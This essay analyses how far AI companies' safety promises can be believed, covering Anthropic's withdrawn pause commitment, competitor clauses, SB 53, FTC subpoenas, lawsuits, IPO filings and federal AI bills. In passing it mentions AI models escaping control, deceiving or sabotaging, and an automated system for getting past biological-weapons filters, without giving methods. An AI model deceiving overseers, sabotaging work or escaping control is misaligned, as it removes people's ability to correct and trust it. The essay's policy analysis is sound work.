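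The date comes from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company says are not hard commitments. It has met some of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished one on October 6, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty program combined. Anthropic set this goal and graded the result itself, but the goal was specific and had a deadline, unlike most voluntary commitments. Meeting it is good evidence that Anthropic does the safety work it plans, but much weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would let a rival overtake it, because the project didn't require that.

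### What the withdrawal cost Anthropic

The pause commitment was supposed to bind Anthropic, because releasing a dangerous model without the promised safeguards would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. But Anthropic withdrew the promise before it came due, and the penalty for withdrawing a promise may be very different from the penalty for breaking one.

Suppose a company gains 10 if its promise is believed, and is certain to be caught and lose 30 if it breaks the promise. That penalty would deter an insincere company from making a promise it could not withdraw. But if the company would lose only 5 by withdrawing the promise before breaking it, it can make the promise insincerely, enjoy the benefit for a few years, withdraw it and still come out 5 ahead. The smaller of the two penalties therefore limits how strongly a promise binds a company that can withdraw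 it.

Anthropic seems to have faced only a small penalty for not keeping the promise. Its revenue grew enormously in 2026, investors valued it very highly at its IPO, and the Future of Life Institute gave it the same grade before and after the change. None of this shows what would have happened if Anthropic had kept the promise, but a large commercial penalty would be hard to reconcile with that growth.

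Anthropic did lose trust among people who follow AI safety closely. One critic recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees had said that the policy bound Anthropic, and others said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepted that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He also said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. He thought a new kind of policy was always likely to change dramatically, and his own earlier writing had openly discussed escape clauses.

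Critics replied that readers had expected Anthropic to adjust the details as it learned more, not to remove the commitment the policy was built around. They argued that a company hasn't really made a promise if it can rewrite the terms whenever it no longer wants to keep them.

The small penalty has several possible explanations. Few people minded strongly, and most customers had probably never heard of the policy. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and people who never believed a promise have little reason to punish its withdrawal. Anthropic's long explanation may also have helped. In the survey experiment by Levy and colleagues, citing new information removed almost all of the penalty for abandoning a promise of restraint.

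The timing fits what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, in which a promise becomes more tempting to abandon as the stakes rise. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the existing threshold for automating research. Crossing it would have required the company to explain fully how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. A company trying to escape its promise would have acted then, but a sincere company would also have found out around that time how demanding the promise would be. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, although the old policy didn't yet require one.

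A notice period would make it harder for a company to withdraw a commitment. Under version 3.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. If it had to announce any weakening six months ahead, staff and governments would have time to respond while the old commitment still applied. A company that expected to keep its commitments would give up little by accepting this requirement.

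### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

OpenAI made the most dramatic promise about competitors in its 2018 Charter. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

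OpenAI was a nonprofit with no chatbot to sell when it wrote the Charter, so it would have given up far less by helping a rival than it would now. The Charter's conditions are also largely left to OpenAI's own judgment. At Davos, Amodei said he thought AI might outdo people at everything within a year or two. If OpenAI believed him and considered Anthropic safety-conscious, the Charter might seem to apply. But OpenAI kept competing, and it could reply that it was just as close itself or that Anthropic's values weren't the right ones, which no outsider could disprove.

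By contrast, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, says OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the danger to the world whatever OpenAI does, and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. Before making a change, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information showing that it is.

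In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that some safeguards have much less value to society unless all the relevant companies apply them. It added that its own adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

| Clause | What rivals must do | What the company may or must do | What it owes the public |
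| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Reach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | A serious effort to get the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Fall clearly behind, or all show strong safety | Must delay until its own safety case or safeguards are strong enough | Regular risk reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own, but not to the rival's level | An announcement, and evidence that it is still more protective |
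| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protocols | May not follow its own framework | Nothing specified |

Outsiders could catch OpenAI breaking its clause, for instance by discovering that it had quietly weakened a safeguard. They could hardly ever catch Google DeepMind, whose clause names no rivals, sets no standard of evidence and doesn't require an announcement. Google DeepMind's reasoning about shared safeguards is sound, since guarding one model's weights achieves less if anyone can download a similar model, but a company with no intention of following its framework could have given the same reasoning.

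OpenAI's clause has a different weakness. Safeguards might be scored from 0 to 10, for example, with most companies at 8 and one careless company at 2. If all the others had OpenAI's clause, they could drop to 3 and still truthfully say that they were more protective than the rival that had set off the change. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each company would apply it to itself and might find that its own contribution to that risk was small.

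Some critics feared that Anthropic's February 2026 policy change, version 3.0, would encourage other companies to weaken their promises. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already adopted their clauses by then, so they weren't reacting to it, although both had followed Anthropic's broader footnote of 2024. Of the three companies' clauses, only Anthropic's current ones can require a company to do more because its rivals are careful, and only if it has strong evidence of their safety. A competitor that wanted to hold Anthropic to its word could publish its own safety case and let outsiders check it, which would make it harder for Anthropic to claim that it lacked such evidence.

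## When a company's words carry legal consequences

Customers and investors hardly punished Anthropic for withdrawing its promise to pause. Courts and regulators can impose heavier penalties, but only for some kinds of statement. A chief executive who tells a podcaster that competition is fierce risks almost nothing at the time, whatever he intends, though lawyers may cite his remark in court if one of his company's models later hurts someone. A company that misstates its own safety practices may have to pay a fine.

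### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

SB 53, California's transparency law, took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legal definition of that risk covers a model materially contributing to more than $1 billion in damage, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law firm ZwillGen explains that large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks.

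New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also give legal weight to what companies write about safety:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final form | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the company must produce | A public framework, a report on each new model, and reports of serious incidents | A public framework, and reports of incidents within 72 hours | A framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office |
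| Who enforces it | California's Attorney General | New York's Attorney General | The European Commission, under the EU's AI Act |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| When fines become possible | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

All three have an outside enforcer, unlike the 2026 White House Accord. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They set the criteria themselves, as companies did after Seoul, but now they must explain their reasoning to a regulator that can fine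 them.

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. The EU could fine a company with that revenue about $2 billion. Amendments to SB 53 had cut its maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. If breaking its framework lets a large company release a model a month early, a $1 million fine won't deter it, even if the state is certain to find out. An official finding that the company had lied might deter it, because customers and other plaintiffs could use the finding in court.

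SB 53 does more to improve detection because it protects whistleblowers, and employees are often the only people who can tell whether a company followed its framework. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that companies must remind safety staff of their rights every year and give anyone who reports a problem monthly updates on the investigation.

One public allegation shows how hard enforcement could be. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with that rating. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have these safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said it had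 meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, and that it had explained this in the safety report published with the model.

The dispute was mostly about the meaning of a sentence in OpenAI's own document. OpenAI may always have intended its reading, but it published the explanation only when the safeguards would have been due. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release. The allegation remained unproven. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and a representative told Fortune that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

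The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law requires a company only to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". A company can also change its plan, but according to PolicyRisk's summary, it must publish any material change within 30 days and briefly explain why. SB 53 therefore increases the penalty for breaking a promise, but a company can still withdraw one easily.

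Companies can also choose which promises the law covers. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its scaling policy as a voluntary document. This is a reasonable way to keep experimental ideas out of a legal filing, but readers who want to know which of Anthropic's promises California can enforce have to start with the compliance framework rather than the better-known scaling policy.

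### Consumer protection and the FTC

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading safety claims without a new AI law because it can already pursue unfair or deceptive business practices. These include statements likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions.

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, as first reported in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links the demands to public concern about frontier models. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for records on security incidents and safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively",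 as quoted in Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026).

Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, and that Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC is still gathering evidence, and a subpoena doesn't show that a company misled anyone.

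The request for marketing materials matters most for admissions of competitive pressure. A truthful admission isn't deceptive, but investigators can use it to argue that a company knew its advertising was wrong. For example, a company might advertise a model as thoroughly tested while its chief executive says in an interview that rivals left no time to test properly. The company could avoid this problem by testing properly or toning down its advertising, but keeping its chief executive out of interviews would probably cost the least.

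The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook's $5 billion payment in 2019 was so large partly because the FTC had accused it of violating a 2012 order. If the current inquiry ends in similar orders, it will be much riskier for Anthropic and OpenAI to make false safety claims than it was before.

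### Admissions as evidence in lawsuits

In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. Attorney General James Uthmeier said Altman and ChatGPT had "chosen the AI race over the safety and security of kids", according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reported that the complaint has ten counts, including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation plus damages. These are allegations, but they show how a prosecutor can turn talk of a race into an accusation.

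To prove negligence, a plaintiff generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. American courts usually let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it. If a leader has said publicly that a danger is real, the company can't easily argue that nobody could have foreseen it. If he has also said that competition made the company less careful, he has helped the plaintiff show that it failed to take reasonable care, and a jury may be more willing to add punitive damages.

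Blaming rivals is a weak legal defense. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboat owners had lost barges in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could apply the same reasoning to AI companies that all skipped the same test.

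This kind of liability can meet Spence's condition that a signal must cost an insincere sender more than a sincere one. Suppose an admission would add 50 to the damages a company pays after a serious accident. A careful company has a 2 percent chance of such an accident, and a careless one has a 10 percent chance. The admission then costs the careful company 1 on average and the careless one 5. If being believed is worth 3 to either company, only the careful one gains by making the admission.

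The example assumes the company can pay. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which warns that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Once damages exceed everything a company owns, adding 50 more changes nothing. The prospect of lawsuits should therefore do more to keep leaders honest about chatbots that harm users than about disasters that would bankrupt the company anyway.

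Candor can also help a defendant. Florida accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. A company that had clearly warned its users would be better able to defend itself against that charge. So lawyers have reason to encourage specific warnings about how a product can fail, and to discourage remarks about why the company released it so soon.

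### Testimony under oath

Lying to Congress about a material fact is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. But the prosecutor has to prove that the witness knew the statement was false, which is very difficult if the witness was describing a belief. In 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies swore before a House subcommittee that they believed nicotine wasn't addictive. The Justice Department investigated but didn't charge any of them with perjury.

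An AI leader who tells Congress "we would slow down if our rivals did" runs even less risk, because he is predicting his own conduct in a situation that may never arise. Nor could anyone prosecute Altman for telling a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that if AI went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". Testimony is more informative when the questions are about past events, such as whether a launch date led the company to shorten a particular test.

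The FTC's interviews could suit such questions better than a public hearing, because the agency's lawyers can compare an executive's answers with internal documents and keep asking follow-up questions. But the public may never read the transcripts, so the answers would mainly inform the agency.

### What companies tell investors

A company selling shares to the public must describe the risks in a prospectus. Under US securities law, buyers can sue if the prospectus misstates or omits something important, and they don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. For example, someone who paid $80 a share could claim $20 a share if the price later fell to $60 because of a hidden problem.

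A company can be held liable for leaving out a serious risk but not for listing one that never happens, so its lawyers list every risk they can. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, about 30 percent of the filing (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, used 38 pages (Moneywise, *SpaceX's IPO filing has a whopping 38 pages of risk factors*), compared with more than 90 for Anthropic. Investors can learn little from the length of these sections. Jay Ritter, an IPO scholar quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, noted that companies commonly disclose sprawling lists of risks.

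The wording is more useful, especially beside what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. Mowshowitz found that the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety:

| Subject | Outside the prospectus | In the prospectus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns that AI could pose existential risks |
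| Competition | A commercial pressure that safety work makes even harder | A reason to automate AI research, since Anthropic would otherwise lose to its rivals |
| Slowing down | Amodei signed a request for tools to pace AI | Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, but the rest has to apply across the industry |

Both accounts of competition can be true. A podcast listener may sympathize with a company that feels pushed to move quickly, while an investor reads in the prospectus that the company plans to do so. Shareholders who bought the stock because of that plan may object if Anthropic later slows down, so the prospectus may increase the pressure that Amodei complains about.

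A public admission may also protect an AI leader from investors' legal claims. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it can't consider only their interests. An investor who has read this can hardly claim to have been deceived if the company gives up some revenue for safety.

Most warnings that something "could" happen carry little information, since honest and dishonest companies both print them. Statements that it has already happened carry more. Anthropic says that its safeguards against misuse "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also says that its most capable models have already shown abilities that could help people develop dangerous weapons. Companies risk lawsuits if they describe something that has already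 happened as only a possibility. Facebook had warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when, shareholders alleged, it already knew that Cambridge Analytica had done so. A federal appeals court let the shareholders sue, and in 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal without deciding the question.

Investors can also check a prospectus against a leader's public remarks. Musk wrote on social media in March 2026 that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX's filing didn't mention the post or discuss whether xAI had lost value, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. SpaceX did warn in general terms that integrating acquired businesses is difficult. Investors could learn more from the post than from that warning, but the post had no consequences for Musk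 until someone compared it with the filing.

SpaceX also lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act as risks to xAI, as MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* notes that companies disclose risks partly to shield themselves from later lawsuits, so listing these laws doesn't mean SpaceX expects to break them. OpenAI's draft filing is confidential, so outsiders can't yet compare its risk factors with Altman's interviews.

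### When lawyers advise silence

Anthropic also warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted by Chakravorti). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a similar warning about "disproportionate regulatory action" over the company's safety views. Anthropic gave up nothing by printing these warnings, but the danger they describe is real and gives every AI company a reason to say less publicly about AI risk.

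Securities law restricts speech more directly before a share sale. Anthropic announced its draft filing under a rule that allows a company to give only basic facts about an offering, so it published little more than that it might go public. Lawyers often tell executives to limit interviews during this period. A leader who stops talking about the AI race in those months may feel as much competitive pressure as before.

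Legal advice can make a leader's silence weaker evidence of insincerity. In the earlier example of 1,000 leaders, 270 of the 300 sincere ones and 420 of the 700 insincere ones spoke up, so a silent leader had only about a 10 percent chance of being sincere. If lawyers persuade two-thirds of the speakers in each group to keep quiet, 90 sincere leaders and 140 insincere ones still speak, and a leader who makes an admission still has a 39 percent chance of being sincere. But the silent group now contains 210 sincere leaders and 560 insincere ones. A silent leader's chance of being sincere is therefore 27 percent, close to the 30 percent a listener would have assumed before hearing anything.

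Because of liability, lawyers will discourage specific admissions more than general ones. A leader can safely say "Competition is intense," but saying "We cut the testing period from six weeks to two because a rival was about to launch" could lose the company a lawsuit. Listeners would learn most from the specific admissions, so a leader who makes one anyway deserves more credit than one who complains about the race in general. SB 53 creates a milder version of this problem, because a company can lower its risk of violating its own framework by promising less in it.

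Lawmakers could protect candor the way American courts already protect repairs. If a landlord fixes a broken stair after a tenant falls, the tenant generally can't use the repair to prove negligence, because otherwise landlords might leave stairs broken. A similar rule for admissions about safety would encourage leaders to speak, but it would also remove the legal risk of speaking, so insincere leaders would speak too. Protecting detailed reports to a regulator that can check them would avoid much of that problem, because a false report could still bring a penalty.

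## What companies did when binding rules were proposed

A leader can ask for regulation for years without saying which rules he would accept. Once a legislator publishes a bill, the leader's company has to support it, oppose it, ask for changes or keep quiet, and outsiders can compare that choice with what the leader said. AI companies faced this choice on several American bills between 2024 and 2026.

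### The proposals and the companies' positions

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test for catastrophic risks, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and the state could have sued them after a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. Newsom signed one of them, SB 53, a year after the veto.

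Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how a Senate committee tied the ban to broadband funding, so states that wanted the money would have had to comply. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Federal bills that would regulate the companies came next. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the first, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. In December, Lori Trahan put forward a revised version, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members released a draft of the SAFE AI Act.

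A dash in the table means that the company had no widely reported position by December 4, 2026.

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Leaned in favor after amendments (letter to the governor, August 2024) | Opposed (letter to the bill's author, August 2024) | Opposed (letter to legislators, summer 2024) | Opposed (letter to the bill's author, June 2024) | Supported (Musk's post on X, August 2024) |
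| Ban on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed (Amodei's *New York Times* essay, June 2025) | Had asked for federal law to override state laws (White House submission, March 2025) | Had asked for the same (White House submission, March 2025) | Lobbied for it (*Financial Times* report, June 2025) | — |
| SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed (company post, September 2025) | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead (letter to the governor, August 2025) | Trade groups it belongs to opposed it (2025) | Called it a positive step after the signing (spokesperson, September 2025) | — |
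| FRONTIER Act, first version (July 2026) | Circulated its own draft bill (leaked October 2026) | Supported parts, including audits (Chris Lehane's remarks in Washington, September 2026) | — | — | — |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (December 2026) | — | — | — | — | — |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | — | — | — | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act draft (December 2026) | — | — | — | — | — |

The two submissions from March 2025 came before the ban and don't show that OpenAI or Google wanted this version, which set no federal rules to replace the state ones. But the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ban.

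Anthropic's response to SB 1047 shows how a company can object to a bill without opposing regulation. In July 2024 it said it would support the bill if legislators changed it. It objected to a new state agency and to penalties for developers whose models hadn't yet harmed anyone. Legislators dropped the agency and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. An insincere company would have been more likely to find a new objection. However, Anthropic offered only lukewarm support and got a weaker bill in return.

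OpenAI argued that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier AI, because a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and the issue involved national security. Two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that Altman kept calling for regulation but opposed it when a real bill appeared. OpenAI said they had mischaracterized its position.

OpenAI's argument implied that it would support a suitable federal bill, and in September 2026 it partly did. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had endorsed the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement, the first time the company had backed a federal mandate of this kind. But according to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), that version of the bill would also have overridden new state laws on audits,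 incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. OpenAI may have wanted the audits, the limits on states, or both. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, so OpenAI's response to it should show how much the audits mattered to the company.

The companies have also split over a Massachusetts bill that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks (The Information, *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*). So even companies whose leaders describe the race in similar terms may want different rules.

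### How a position on a bill can mislead

Some people who want strict regulation oppose particular bills for good reasons. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a safety-minded lawyer, called the FRONTIER Act's much longer predecessor the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. He still judged that it would do more harm than good as written, because it overrode so many state laws. An AI company could reach the same conclusion. Its objection is more believable if it also says which changes would win its support.

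A company may risk very little by supporting a bill that is unlikely to pass. On the day OpenAI backed the audit requirement, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected none of three Senate AI bills to move. Two days later, Saxena (2026) noted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor.

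How much a company risks by endorsing a bill depends on how much the endorsement changes the bill's chances. Suppose a company would lose 40 units if a bill became law and gains 10 from looking cooperative. If its endorsement raises the chance of passage from 5 to 8 percent, it loses only 1.2 on average, so it comes out ahead by endorsing a bill it dislikes. It would be better off keeping quiet only if its endorsement raised the chance by more than 25 percentage points. Lobbying for the bill in private, or accepting a deadline that rivals are trying to remove, would therefore be better evidence of support than a public statement. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should make endorsing the December bills riskier for a company that doesn't want them.

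A company can also let its trade associations oppose a bill for it. The Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, which both have Google as a member, lobbied against SB 53. This allowed Google to benefit from the opposition without writing a letter that anyone could compare with Hassabis's speeches. But a trade association has many members, so its position may not be the one Google would have chosen. Outsiders could ask Google whether it agreed with the two groups, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

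Companies that already published a safety framework, as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all did, also gave up fairly little by supporting SB 53. The December bills would require much more. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, with a system for evaluating advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.

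The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what AI leaders say they want. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government's AI testing center require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Since the limits could apply to every American frontier company, a leader who says he would slow down if his rivals did has little reason to oppose that power in principle. He could still object that it wouldn't bind Chinese companies, or that the draft is badly written. Most of the Act's measures wouldn't start for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait given the pace of AI.

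The leaders' requests have already influenced legislators, whatever the leaders intended. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". He liked the idea of independent monitors inside the companies and wanted the law to require them everywhere. He introduced the MONITOR Act less than three months later.

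### Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

On May 16, 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that would license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license of a company that didn't meet safety standards. He suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape human control, and he wanted independent experts to audit the companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes this as a period when OpenAI "openly advocated" licensing.

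On May 8, 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He said he still thought some policy was good but had become more afraid that it would go too far. He also said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules.

A license to develop a model differs from approval to release one, but either would let the government stop OpenAI from selling a product. Altman could have changed his mind honestly. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model in January 2025 that rivaled OpenAI's best, and a license binding only American companies would not have slowed DeepSeek. His answer was also a kind of admission of competitive pressure, but he now treated competition as a reason against regulation rather than for it.

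The political climate had also changed. In 2023 ChatGPT had alarmed the senators, and they were receptive to licensing. By 2025 the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted light regulation, and so did the White House. Altman's position suited the people in power both times, so it's impossible to tell from the two hearings whether he was responding to China or to Washington. His response to European regulation in 2023 is better evidence, because the European Union was close to passing a law while Congress had hardly begun. About a week after asking senators for licensing, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's AI Act, though he soon added that it had no plans to go. He may have thought the European rules were worse than the ones he had proposed, but he was less enthusiastic about the law that was more likely to pass.

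The MONITOR Act would require something like the approval that Altman called disastrous in 2025. Supporting it would return him to roughly his 2023 position. If he opposes it, he could explain what has changed since then and whether he would accept any license.

### Amodei's proposal to let the government block models

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that AI's risks had become clear enough for binding regulation. He compared frontier models to airplanes, which can't fly commercially until they pass inspection. Qualified outsiders would have to test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers:

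- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control
- automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

The government could block or reverse a model's release if the tests showed unacceptable risks. Companies would also have to protect their model weights and promptly report safety incidents. Amodei wanted the blocking power to cover only those four dangers, with protections against political favoritism.

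The essay also explains why Anthropic hadn't asked for this earlier. Amodei thought that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could easily have required the wrong things. He said this had happened with Anthropic's own scaling policy. If a company fixes its requirements in advance, he wrote, 95 percent of its compliance work may go to those that turn out to matter very little. This concern gave him "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, and Anthropic instead supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

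Critics say such rules favor incumbents. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, as Anthropic had wanted, and that Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of startups, so harming them would make no sense. The reply is convincing for startups that buy Anthropic's models but less so for startups that want to compete with it. The June essay doesn't discuss the objection.

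The objection applies more strongly to the testing requirement than to the blocking power. Suppose that testing a model costs $20 million. Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so the test would cost it 0.03 percent of its revenue. A new competitor with revenue of $500 million would pay 4 percent. Dominant firms are known to benefit from raising their rivals' costs in this way. The blocking power, however, would fall mainly on the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. A blocked model could cost one of them billions of dollars while a rival's product stayed on sale. A company that wanted regulation only to keep competitors out would therefore ask for the tests and try to make the blocking power hard to use.

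### Anthropic's draft bill

Four months later, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, using SB 53's thresholds for damage and casualties. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

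Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would then have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluators' findings. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft didn't require it to consider how releasing the model might harm the public. Critics added that the evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

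The draft would have replaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which Anthropic had supported. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it was under existing law.

A month earlier, a coalition of safety and consumer groups had told Senate leaders that a federal law should, at minimum, include binding standards set by the government, require independent audits, and leave states free to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published their letter. Anthropic's draft required audits but didn't meet the other two conditions. Of the three December proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to these conditions.

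Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft reflected proposals the company had advocated since June. That is partly true. Amodei had asked for protections against arbitrary government decisions, and a court hearing is one. Anthropic had a specific reason to worry about such decisions, since the Trump administration had suspended two of its models earlier that year. But Amodei had also written that models should have to meet "high standards of safety", and the draft would never have allowed the Commerce Department to set such standards.

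Hashim acknowledges that the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its security requirements and its treatment of automated AI research. A company trying only to protect itself would have had little reason to add those provisions. So the draft fits a company that wants some binding rules and also fears the officials who would enforce them. It fits less well with the urgency of Amodei's June essay, because Congress would have had to pass another law each time the rules needed strengthening.

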